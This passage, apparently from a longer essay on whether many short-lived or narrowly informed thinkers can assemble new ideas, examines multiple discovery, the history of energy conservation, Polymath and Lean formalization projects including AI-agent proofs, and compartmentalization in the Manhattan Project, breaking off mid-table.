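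The fit is worse for large multiples. With μ at 0.85, Merton's list should contain about 13 discoveries made by four or more people, but it contains 34. Some discoveries probably attracted far more attempts than others, and a single value of μ can't account for that.

The estimate of missed discoveries is even less reliable, because nobody can list them. Models with different assumptions, for example that news of a success stops other people from trying, can produce the same pattern of multiple discoveries but different numbers of missed ones.

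### How often do scientists duplicate each other now?

A list of independent discoveries shows that they happen, but not how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that started from a whole population of discoveries. One of the best, by Hill and Stein, covers structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. They normally submit each finished model to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein, which happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

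An older survey gives a similar rate. In 1966 Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever published their results before they could. Nearly two-thirds said yes, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten to publication over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

Clancy used these figures to estimate how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if a researcher gives up on it. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, which Clancy thinks plausible for an important idea, the chance that nobody publishes it falls to 12 per cent. Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many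 submissions as the median group.

The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and many conceptual insights are probably like this. Before the 1980s, for instance, hardly anyone had reason to look for the link between Fermat's Last Theorem and the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture.

Even a large community can miss something for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, he learned that they had worked extensively on such problems. The Americans had the ability and the time, but fewer of them worked in the relevant areas, partly because they had no equivalent of the school Andrei Kolmogorov had built in Moscow.

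### Twelve people and the conservation of energy

So far, each discoverer has had the whole idea. A tree of bounded thinkers might instead have to assemble an idea from parts held by different people. The historian Thomas Kuhn described something like this in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959). The law of conservation of energy states that energy can change from one form to another, for example from motion to heat, while the total stays the same. Kuhn named twelve "pioneers" who had each grasped essential parts of the idea. Katzir (2019), in *Employment Before Formulation*, gives Kuhn's division:

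| What they had | Pioneers |
|---|---|
| A general law, with calculations that applied it | Mayer, Joule, Colding, Helmholtz |
| A fixed rate of exchange between heat and work | Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann, Hirn |
| A general idea without a measurable quantity of energy | Mohr, Grove, Faraday, Liebig |

Kuhn thought that three influences led several scientists to the idea of energy conservation. They knew of more and more processes that turned one force of nature into another, many of them were interested in engines, and some believed that a single indestructible force lay behind everything.

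The parts did not all fit together. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, describe how the French engineer Sadi Carnot explained the steam engine in 1824 by comparing it to a water mill. Water does work by falling to a lower level, and none of it disappears. Carnot argued that heat likewise does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, without any of it disappearing.

In 1845 James Joule reported an experiment in which falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a container of water and warmed it. By his measurements, heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as an 890-pound weight does in falling one foot. Joule concluded that motion can become heat and heat can become motion. If so, an engine must use up some of its heat, which Carnot had denied in print.

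Anyone who had collected the pioneers' publications would have had claims that contradicted each other. In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius showed how to resolve this. He kept Carnot's idea that an engine needs heat to pass from a hot body to a cold one, but dropped the claim that all the heat reaches the cold one, since the engine turns some of it into work.

Clausius got the parts of his idea from other people's writing, so a shared record can carry material for an insight from one mind to another. But he had to understand both accounts well enough to see which part of Carnot's to give up, and a worker who knew only one could not have done so.

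### Was it one idea?

Later historians have doubted that Kuhn's pioneers discovered the same thing. Yehuda Elkana argued that they were answering different questions. A British group wanted to know how efficiently one kind of power could produce another, while a mostly German group was interested in animal heat and in what nature conserves. Kenneth Caneva concluded that Colding, one of the four pioneers Kuhn credited most, had no concept of energy or its conservation. Crosbie Smith went further and treated energy conservation as something a group of British scientists constructed, rather than discovered, as part of a new kind of physics.

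The same problem affects the older lists. Ogburn and Thomas list three inventors of the typewriter, with dates from 1847 to 1875. How many multiples a historian finds depends partly on how different two inventions can be and still count as the same. A historian who knows what earlier work led to can easily group it under one name.

But people can make progress with parts of an idea before anyone has stated the whole. Katzir found that, from the late 1810s, scientists used vague versions of the principle of energy conservation to get new results about light, electricity and heat. Some argued that power cannot come from nothing. Few of these scientists had a clear concept of energy, and they used different names for whatever they thought nature conserved.

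Michael Faraday used an argument of this kind about the electric battery. Its inventor, Alessandro Volta, thought that contact between two different metals was enough to produce a current. If so, a battery could keep doing work without using anything up. Faraday concluded that the current had to come from a chemical reaction that consumed something. Peter Roget, who wrote the thesaurus, had already made a similar criticism of Volta's theory.

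Even so, Kuhn's case is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it once seemed. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper presented in Edinburgh in July 2026, expands the list to 20 pioneers and finds that almost all of them either had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. The chemist Justus Liebig, for example, criticised the idea of a special "vital force" in living things. The paper calls his argument incoherent, but it prompted both Robert Mayer and Hermann Helmholtz to think about where animals get their heat and their power to do work.

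This makes the case more encouraging for a group with a shared record, because a muddled contribution can help if the next reader knows enough to see what is wrong with it. It is less encouraging for a tree, where Liebig's argument would go only to the person who had asked for it, who might reject it.

### What a replacement needs

Multiple discovery shows that one person can often replace another. Critics of bounded thinkers can accept this, because they object to replacing a long career with a short one. For example, another number theorist with seven years to work on Fermat's Last Theorem might have been able to replace Wiles.

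Most co-discoverers, like Darwin and Wallace, had spent years in their fields. Joule began by building electric motors in the late 1830s and measuring how much zinc their batteries consumed. By the time of his paddle-wheel experiment, he had been working on the relationship between power and the cost of producing it for several years. James Maynard and Terence Tao independently found the same new way to study gaps between prime numbers in 2013. Maynard had recently completed a doctorate in number theory, and Tao was one of the world's leading mathematicians.

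Mayer, a doctor with little training in physics, is the most awkward case for the critics. In 1840, while serving on a Dutch ship in the East Indies, he noticed that the blood in sailors' veins was unusually red. He concluded that their bodies needed to burn less food to keep warm in the tropics, which led him to think about heat and work in general. By the summer of 1841 he had written a paper on the conservation of force. It contained elementary mistakes, and the journal he sent it to did not publish it, but a better version appeared elsewhere in 1842. He found the idea within about a year, then needed more time and study to develop it. That is far less time than Wiles or Darwin needed, but still hundreds of times longer than a one-day life.

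In Simonton's formula, the disagreement is about p, each person's chance of success. Increasing the number of people tenfold would raise μ from 0.85 to 8.5 and reduce the chance that they all fail from 43 per cent to about one in 5,000. But this assumes the new people are as well prepared as the old ones. If someone with only a day has a thousandth of the chance, it takes a thousand times as many people to get the same result. If one day gives no chance, adding people doesn't help. We can't tell from the lists of multiples how p changes with working time, because their compilers recorded who made each discovery and when, but not how long it took.

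The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Thousands of copies of one person with the same reading material may all overlook the same thing, and would then count as far fewer than thousands of attempts.

Merton noted that scientists have often published discoveries that nobody noticed until someone else made them again. He thought duplication was useful partly because an idea that several people announce is more likely to reach those who need it. The duplicated proofs in Vaniver's tree would not have this benefit, because each would reach only the person who had asked for it.

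### Listening to laboratory meetings

Historical records rarely show who contributed which part of an idea. To find out, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar followed four molecular biology laboratories for about a year. He recorded the scientists at work, attended their weekly meetings, interviewed them and read their drafts. *How Scientists Build Models* describes the meetings as one of the places where the scientists did much of their reasoning and made new discoveries. One person might report a result, another propose an explanation and a third notice what followed from it. Dunbar called this distributed reasoning.

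Much of this reasoning started with surprises. According to a *Wired* account quoted in Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, more than half of the researchers' data was unexpected, even though they mostly used established techniques. They then had to decide whether a strange result was a mistake or a discovery, often by comparing it with something they already knew.

Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Forty were to the same organism, 57 to a different organism, and only two to anything outside biology. *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, by Dunbar and Blanchette, found that the scientists often drew on similarities in how things worked, whereas people in most laboratory experiments on analogy are reminded of things that merely look alike. According to *Kevin Dunbar*, PopTech's summary of a 2010 talk, laboratories that made little progress tended to explain results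 from the bacterium *E. coli* only by comparing them with other *E. coli* results.

In an example from *Wired*, two laboratories found that the proteins they wanted to measure stuck to a filter. One lab, made up of *E. coli* specialists, spent several weeks trying one fix after another. The other, which included chemists, biologists and medical students, solved the problem after about ten minutes of discussion at a meeting.

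Each player in Ought's relay also had ten minutes, but these scientists had years of different training, could interrupt each other, and all knew what the experiment was for. The example supports the critics' point about preparation, but it counts against the idea that all the preparation has to be in one head. It also covers only one problem, a technical one, and a better way to stop proteins sticking to a filter need not involve a new way of representing anything.

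Dunbar's method was also limited because, as Trickett, Trafton and Schunn point out, he studied fairly large groups in semi-formal meetings. This leaves open how scientists reason alone or in pairs. If someone worked on an idea alone for a month and then explained it at a meeting, the recordings would capture only the explanation.

### Small teams and distant colleagues

Other researchers have studied collaboration through millions of publications. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that develops an existing one, and used later citations to do so. For each paper they counted three kinds of later paper:

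- a, those that cite the paper but none of its references
- b, those that cite both the paper and some of its references
- c, those that cite some of its references but not the paper

The disruption score is then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If there are ten later papers, with a = 6, b = 2 and c = 2, the score is 0.4. The reasoning is that people who build on a really new idea no longer need to cite what came before it.

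Smaller teams had higher scores, and a paper's typical ranking fell by about 70 percentiles as the number of authors rose from one to 50. At face value, this suggests that individuals and small teams are better at finding new ideas, while large teams are better at carrying them out.

The score is a doubtful measure of conceptual insight, though. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, showed that longer reference lists lower it even when the work is no less original. Later authors are much more likely to cite one of a paper's references if it has 60 than if it has ten. When Petersen and colleagues allowed for such effects, the link between the score and team size was very small, and it reversed above about eight authors. A 50-author team is also a poor stand-in for a tree of bounded thinkers.

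Teams whose members work far apart are a somewhat closer comparison, because they rely more on messages and documents. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, studied 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from 28 per cent for teams in one place to 22 per cent for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. The study also found, from authors' statements of who did what, that members of distant teams were less likely to help conceive the research and more likely to do technical work, such as running experiments or analysing data.

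These statements are better evidence than the disruption score, which has the same faults here as in the study of team size. They suggest that people find it harder to develop an idea together at a distance than to divide the work once they have one. But a simpler explanation may be that someone who has already planned a study looks for a distant specialist to do a particular measurement. In that case, distance did not prevent them from thinking together, because the idea was already developed.

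## Can a hard mathematical problem be cut up among many people?

Mathematicians have left an unusually good record of how groups divide up their thinking. Since 2009, some have worked on research problems on public blogs, where every comment has a date and usually a name.

### A proof in blog comments

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together by each contributing a little in public. He posted a problem, background reading and rules for taking part, and called the project Polymath1. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009), the first replies came from a university mathematician, an Arizona high-school teacher and Terence Tao.

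The problem was about a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On the ordinary board, you can break every line of three by removing the squares along one diagonal. The density Hales–Jewett theorem implies that on a board with enough dimensions, even if you keep only 1 per cent of the squares, they will contain a complete line, whichever ones you choose. The same is true of any other percentage above zero.

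Mathematicians had already proved this with complex methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more direct proof. According to *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, an account of the project, he chose the problem carefully. He was fairly sure a direct proof existed, because closely related theorems had one, and he brought an approach he had not managed to make work alone.

Six weeks later the group had a convincing outline of a proof, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' memories of a later project. People had written more than 1,000 mathematical comments by about that time, but the project's own timeline listed only 23 people as having made notable contributions. Ryan O'Donnell did most of the write-up, which took closer to six months. Emmanuel Kowalski, who watched Polymath1 and joined the later project,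 thought it was closer to a "standard" collaboration than to a massive one, except that anybody could join at any time.

Other Polymath projects had mixed results. Groups working on International Mathematical Olympiad problems always solved them within 48 hours. Several projects on research problems started well but stalled when the first promising ideas failed and people lost interest.

### From 70,000,000 to 246

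The eighth project, on gaps between prime numbers, makes it easier to separate new ideas from improvements to old ones. Some primes differ by only two, such as 11 and 13, but in early 2013 nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. That May, Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved it for a distance of 70,000,000.

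Zhang's argument uses patterns of numbers. If you slide the pattern 0, 2, 6 along the number line, it lands on 5, 7, 11 and later on 11, 13, 17, which are all primes. The pattern 0, 2, 4 can't keep landing on three primes, because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3. Zhang proved that any pattern of 3,500,000 numbers without an obstacle of this kind lands on at least two primes infinitely often. He had a suitable pattern shorter than 70,000,000, so infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70,000,000 apart.

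Other people could therefore improve his result by finding a shorter pattern, or by proving that a pattern with fewer numbers was enough. Finding shorter patterns was easy to begin with. The first gains required reading only two pages of Zhang's paper, and Tao found it hard to resist a world record that might take ten minutes' effort, the length of one turn in Ought's relay. By June, Tao and others had turned the discussion into Polymath8, which soon had five teams:

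- Two teams improved different estimates of how evenly the primes are spread.
- A third combined these estimates into one result.
- A fourth used that result to work out how many numbers a pattern needed.
- A fifth searched for the shortest pattern with that many numbers.

Tao compared this to a factory production line. Each improvement went to the next team, and the bound fell almost daily for several weeks before stopping at 4,680, with patterns of only 632 numbers. The paper was 163 pages long, and Tao noted that nobody had needed to understand the whole argument at once during the research. Wouter Castryck, who searched for patterns, admitted that he had not understood every detail.

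Supporters of factored cognition would hope to see this, but some participants needed the whole picture. Andrew Sutherland, who also worked on patterns, gave part of the credit to a leader who could see all of it. Kowalski checked the entire paper line by line and thought that a similar paper written without Tao's guidance might have had serious correctness problems.

In October 2013, while the group was finishing its paper, James Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he soon reduced to 600. He had worked on closely related problems as a graduate student and had stayed out of Polymath8 because he did not want to compete with it. One day he went back to ideas from several months earlier and saw how to get past the obstacles that had stopped him.

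Maynard changed the sieve, the part of the argument that turns information about primes into a result about patterns. The sieve gives each position of the pattern a weight, which tends to be higher when the numbers there have few small factors. If the weighted average number of primes is above one, some position must contain at least two primes. In the older method, the weight depended on the factors of the numbers' product, but Maynard let it depend on the factors of each number separately, which gave him far more freedom in choosing the weights. He did not need the new estimates of how primes are spread, the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the group's. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, called the new proof "much simpler".

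Maynard then joined the group for a second phase, and together they reached 246:

| Bound | Reached | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | May 2013 | Zhang's proof that there is a bound at all |
| 4,680 | Summer 2013 | Polymath8's improvements to each part of Zhang's argument |
| 600 | Autumn 2013 | Maynard's new sieve |
| 246 | Spring 2014 | Larger computations and refinements of Maynard's sieve |

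The group had reduced the bound by a factor of about 15,000, mostly by improving a known method. Maynard reduced it by a factor of less than eight, but he did so by changing the method. The bound helped coordinate the volunteers because everyone could see whether a change had helped, but they could not learn from it that a different sieve would make much of their work unnecessary.

The group did not have Maynard's idea, but it may have been capable of it. Its leader, Tao, was independently reaching similar conclusions, and the group had set out to improve Zhang's argument, not to replace it. In the second phase it had a smaller idea of its own. Maynard had a bound of 12 that assumed an unproved conjecture, and to beat it the group had to raise a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2. The group raised it from 1.845 to 1.951 and then got stuck. After several weeks the participants stumbled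 on what they called an "epsilon trick", which allowed a wider choice of weights with a small penalty and raised the measure to 2.018. That lowered the bound to 8, under a stronger conjecture, and further work lowered it to 6.

The unconditional record of 246 lasted 12 years. According to Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 in 2026 and AI systems lowered it to 186, still using a sieve of Maynard's type.

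### Blueprints

Kowalski's line-by-line check is work that a computer can take over if somebody formalizes the proof. This means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, where every definition and step is precise enough for a program to check. To share out the rewriting, mathematicians use a blueprint, a plan that splits the proof into small linked statements. If the goal were to prove that no fraction squared equals 2, the blueprint might contain these:

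- A: If the square of a whole number is even, the number is even.
- B: Every fraction equals one whose top and bottom have no common factor.
- C: No fraction squared equals 2.

Suppose C follows from A and B. One volunteer can prove A without knowing what it is for. Another can prove C immediately, because Lean lets her use A and B while they are still marked as unproved. Once all the proofs are in, Lean confirms that they fit together. A long chain of reasoning therefore doesn't have to take a long time, because the blueprint gives everyone the intermediate results in advance.

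The Liquid Tensor Experiment divided the work of checking a proof among volunteers. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for help checking a theorem about liquid vector spaces that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that he was not entirely sure the proof was right. Johan Commelin organised volunteers to formalize it, and Commelin (2022) announced that they had finished on 14 July 2022. In slides for the Topos Institute (2022), he noted that contributors could choose the parts that suited them and "don't need to understand the big picture". If their part passed the check, they could be sure it would fit with the rest.

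An earlier project, Flyspeck, formalized Thomas Hales's proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof's few hundred printed pages became roughly half a million lines of code.

Blueprints are good evidence that strangers can carry out and check parts of a very hard proof without understanding the whole. They are much weaker evidence that strangers can find such a proof, because Scholze, Clausen and Hales had their proofs before anyone divided them into parts. The people who wrote the blueprints' statements also had to know the proof well enough to decide how to divide it.

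### Twenty-two million small questions

The Equational Theories Project divided a problem before anybody knew the answers. Tao started it in September 2024, and more than 50 people took part. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports its results.

The project was about operations, which combine two things to give a third, as addition combines 2 and 3 to give 5. Some operations obey laws. In addition, for example, the order doesn't matter (x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ is the operation), and neither does the grouping ((x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z)). The participants asked whether each of the 4,694 simplest laws implies each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

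To show that one law does not imply another, you need an operation that obeys the first and breaks the second. The game of rock, paper, scissors provides one. Let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays y, or x itself if they are the same. The order doesn't matter, but the grouping does:

(rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors

rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock

A law about order does not imply the law about grouping. One counterexample can answer many questions at once, because the same operation may satisfy hundreds of laws and fail hundreds of others.

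The participants also saved work by combining answers. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. They needed to formalize only 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, less than 3 per cent of the total, and programs worked out the rest. By April 2025, after about seven months, they had answered every question.

Computers did most of the work. Automated theorem provers (programs that search for proofs) established enough of the true implications for all the others to follow, and people proved only a very small number by hand. Programs looked for counterexamples by trying small tables of values and simple formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by. Human ideas and automated searches quickly settled the vast majority of the false implications, but about two dozen needed delicate constructions of their own.

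Some of these constructions built an infinite table one entry at a time, under rules chosen so that no new entry would break the law. Others started from a small operation that obeyed both laws and enlarged it until the second one failed. The hardest case, showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months and combined many such techniques. Several contributors wrote the final proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

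This case is more encouraging for divided work than a project with a blueprint, because the participants could not draw one up in advance. Bolan and colleagues write that progress came when somebody found a structural idea or a rule of thumb that helped the provers settle more cases. Lean checked each contribution, so the organisers didn't have to know or trust the person who sent it.

The participants still discussed their ideas in a shared chat forum, however, and those working on hard cases could use techniques that others had developed on easier ones. The problem was also already divided into 22 million questions, each with a yes-or-no answer that a computer could check. When the participants asked the same questions about finite operations only, they could not answer one question and its mirror image, and both were still open when they published in December 2025.

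### A proof too long to read

The classification of finite simple groups is an example of a proof divided among many people without a blueprint. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers, and the classification lists them all. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages long, spread across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

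Mathematicians published most of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups between 1950 and the early 1980s, but they had no overall strategy for it until the 1970s. They could not state the theorem precisely while they kept discovering new simple groups. They also made false starts and duplicated some of each other's work. In 1983 they announced that the proof was complete, but it had a gap that they did not fill until 2004, with another 1,221 pages, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

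About a hundred people, each with a career to devote to the subject, could together prove something that was too much for any one of them. But readers then had to work out how hundreds of articles fitted together, and the people who knew were growing old. In 2015 Scientific American described a 350-page book by four specialists as the short version. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, reported that a group of mathematicians was partway through writing out the whole proof again. If they had left this too late, later mathematicians would have inherited a published proof that nobody fully understood.

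In October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, published a complete formal version. Its AI agents found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed changing. The most serious problem was that a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem depended on a false claim. Huxiu reported that Axiom repaired the proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had helped to write the 350-page book. The repair needed a new theorem, which built on Solomon's work from 1976. Checking one small step at a time exposed an error that specialists had missed for 40 years, but people with decades of experience helped to fix it.

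### Who draws up the blueprint now?

By late 2026, AI systems could write most of a formal proof. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes formalizing several major theorems about fluids with collaborators, each in roughly 48 hours. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides basic prompts for formalizing any self-contained paper of less than 150 pages.

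The largest projects differ in who divides the proof. People wrote the blueprint for formalizing Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight dimensions, and an AI system called Gauss helped complete the formal proof in five days, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*. Axiom's staff gave their agents an initial blueprint for the classification of finite simple groups and directed the work, which took 24 days. Huxiu reported that the plan had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

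For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents did much more of the dividing. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude formalized the proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote and proved 29,511 smaller statements. Before anyone worked on a statement, agents other than the one that wrote it usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early.

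Anthropic reported that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of every statement and what it depends on. Chen, Marwaha and colleagues designed the platform so that people can contribute their own AI agents without knowing Lean or even the mathematics (*Prove2Me*, 2026).

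In its 2018 account of iterated amplification, OpenAI assumed that people would have to identify the smaller parts of a task. AI agents can now do this themselves for a proof that already exists. But Claude's agents started from a known argument, which Wiles had spent seven years looking for. They followed a published version of the proof by Wiles and Taylor, and took the opening steps from a blueprint that a team at Imperial College London had written.

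The Chinese project FormaTheoria gives some idea of how far such a division can go. Its system starts from the original books and papers and automatically works out which results depend on which. In seven months it formalized four theorems on the way to the classification of finite simple groups. The last theorem rests on 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependencies among them is 458 long, as Han reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026). Doing independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast, a useful gain but small compared with the number of statements.

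AI systems still have the most trouble writing the smaller statements. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gave leading models 341 theorems from advanced mathematics, with proofs written for human readers. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether the model could build the missing definitions and intermediate results.

People also have to decide what the statements mean, because Lean only checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a system that turns a paper into a graph of statements and proves them, but pauses for the paper's author to clarify any ambiguous statement.

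A checked proof may not help anyone understand the theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. The sphere-packing team threw away the AI's code after finding that tidying it was not worth the effort. Buzzard praised the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem but planned to continue his own project, which formalizes a more modern version of the proof. This matters for safety because a group can now be certain that its result is correct even when no person in it can follow the reasoning.

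### Did any group assemble its central idea?

The projects divided very different kinds of work:

| Project | What people or agents divided | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | The search for a proof | Gowers's starting approach and other people's comments |
| Polymath8, to 4,680 | Improvements to a known proof | Zhang |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Checking | Clausen and Scholze |
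| Flyspeck | Checking | Hales |
| Equational Theories Project | Casework and the search for constructions | Various participants, with techniques combined in the hardest case |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Large parts of the proof, over decades | Many specialists |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Rewriting and checking | Wiles and the mathematicians he built on |

Polymath1 and the hardest case of the Equational Theories Project are the best candidates for a new representation that a group assembled from separate parts. They are evidence against the critics' premise that a group cannot do this, but they are not conclusive, because one participant may have done most of the combining. Polymath1's comments are still public, so a historian could check this by tracing each step of the proof to the people who suggested it.

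The two projects provide much less evidence about bounded thinkers. Maynard found it easy to work on Polymath in short bursts while travelling, but he remembered the problem between bursts and had a doctorate's worth of preparation. He and Sutherland were both surprised by how much time they gave it, and Sutherland spent most of a summer on it. Participants in both projects could also read everyone else's contributions, which workers in HCH cannot do.

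## Did keeping workers in the dark slow the Manhattan Project?

Unlike the Polymath projects, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, mostly kept its workers from seeing what the others were doing. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. This practice, called compartmentalization, gave many workers almost as narrow a view of the whole as a worker in HCH has.

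### "Stick to your knitting!"

Well over 600,000 people worked on the project, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. Many of them built or ran the huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, and at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, workers could not discuss their jobs with anyone else, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled decades later, in *Los Alamos From Below*, that senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb would work, and that the people under them had no idea what they were making.

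Groves argued in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that the rule improved efficiency as well as security, because people got on with their own work instead of satisfying their curiosity. His one exception was that anyone who thought something would delay the project by even a day was to telephone him directly, bypassing their superiors.

The rule's record on security was mixed, though nobody can count the leaks it prevented. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's security forces caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. One of those spies, Klaus Fuchs, carried secrets out in a car that he once lent to his friend Feynman.

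Groves also wanted to keep even harmless-looking details from outsiders whose scientific knowledge might let them guess the rest, according to passages of his memoir in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025). He evidently believed that a well-prepared person who saw enough scattered parts could assemble the whole.

### Open discussion inside the fence

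Los Alamos was the main exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff because he thought such exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems. According to a recollection quoted in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he made clear to each person that their work mattered to the whole project.

When Feynman arrived in 1943, Robert Serber used the laboratory's only blackboard to explain everything that an earlier group at Berkeley had worked out about the bomb. Feynman knew little about the subject and spent his days catching up. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, soon started trying out ideas on him, because most of the other senior people were away and Feynman would tell him when he was wrong. Niels Bohr later sought Feynman out for the same frankness.

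Feynman also tells a story that favours short-lived thinkers. Before Los Alamos opened, his colleagues at Princeton sent him to Chicago, where he went from group to group and learned just enough about each problem to start work on it. In one group, he asked why they didn't do it another way. Half an hour later, the man he was talking to had solved a problem that had occupied the group for three months. Feynman's years of training in physics helped, and the group's three months of work may have helped too by making the difficulty easy to explain, but he hadn't spent those months on the problem himself.

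### How implosion went from a neglected idea to the main plan

The laboratory's most important change of approach was to adopt implosion, which sets off a bomb by compressing its nuclear material. The original plan was to use a gun to fire two pieces together. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, traces how the plan changed:

1. In the summer of 1942, physicists at a conference in Berkeley discussed an early version of implosion but paid it little attention, because the gun seemed simpler.
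2. During the first year at Los Alamos, Seth Neddermeyer ran a small programme of implosion experiments.
3. In the autumn of 1943, the mathematician John von Neumann examined Neddermeyer's results. He was an expert on the physics of explosions and advised several military research centres. He argued that implosion might need less of the scarce nuclear material, and by early 1944 the laboratory's leaders were taking it more seriously.
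4. By the summer of 1944, measurements by Emilio Segrè's group had shown that the gun would not work with plutonium. The project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the following summer, but enough plutonium for several. Los Alamos then put its main effort into implosion.

Bethe had already reorganised the theoretical division that spring to deal with the new problem. Rudolf Peierls, who arrived from Britain in February, contributed a calculation method based on his earlier work on blast waves. In September Robert Christy proposed the design the laboratory eventually chose.

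The basic idea of implosion was easy to state in 1942, but it took several people two years to establish that it was worth pursuing. Neddermeyer had the experiments, von Neumann knew the relevant mathematics, and Segrè had the measurements that ruled out the alternative. This is some evidence against the critics' premise that a group cannot assemble a new approach from parts that different people hold. It also suggests that someone prepared by other work, as von Neumann was, doesn't always need a long acquaintance with the particular problem. He was already pressing for implosion during his first visit, according to Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*.

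It is harder to say how much the open discussions contributed. Oppenheimer had invited von Neumann as a consultant, and a strict need-to-know rule would have let von Neumann see Neddermeyer's experiments if whoever applied it had realised he needed to. Somebody had to know enough about both men's work to bring them together.

The same was true of Naomi Livesay, a mathematician. When she arrived in February 1944, the group that had hired her no longer needed her. Bethe heard that she had experience with IBM punched-card machines. The laboratory had ordered several of them for calculations about the gun, and had just decided, partly at von Neumann's urging, to use them for implosion. Livesay was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training in running them.

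### Feynman's computing group

Most of the people who operated these machines were soldiers with technical training. They fed packs of cards through one machine after another without knowing what the numbers meant. Feynman, who later took charge of them, recalled that they had finished only three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for him to give them a lecture about the project. Feynman called the result a "complete transformation". They worked at night without supervision, invented better procedures, and finished nine problems in three months.

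The surviving records support the story but suggest a smaller improvement. Lewis counts eight finished problems by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. Archer thinks the lecture probably took place in April 1945, after a month in which the group finished nothing, and counts 12 problems in the four months from April to July.

| Account | Earlier work | Later work | Increase in monthly rate |
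|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman's recollection | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
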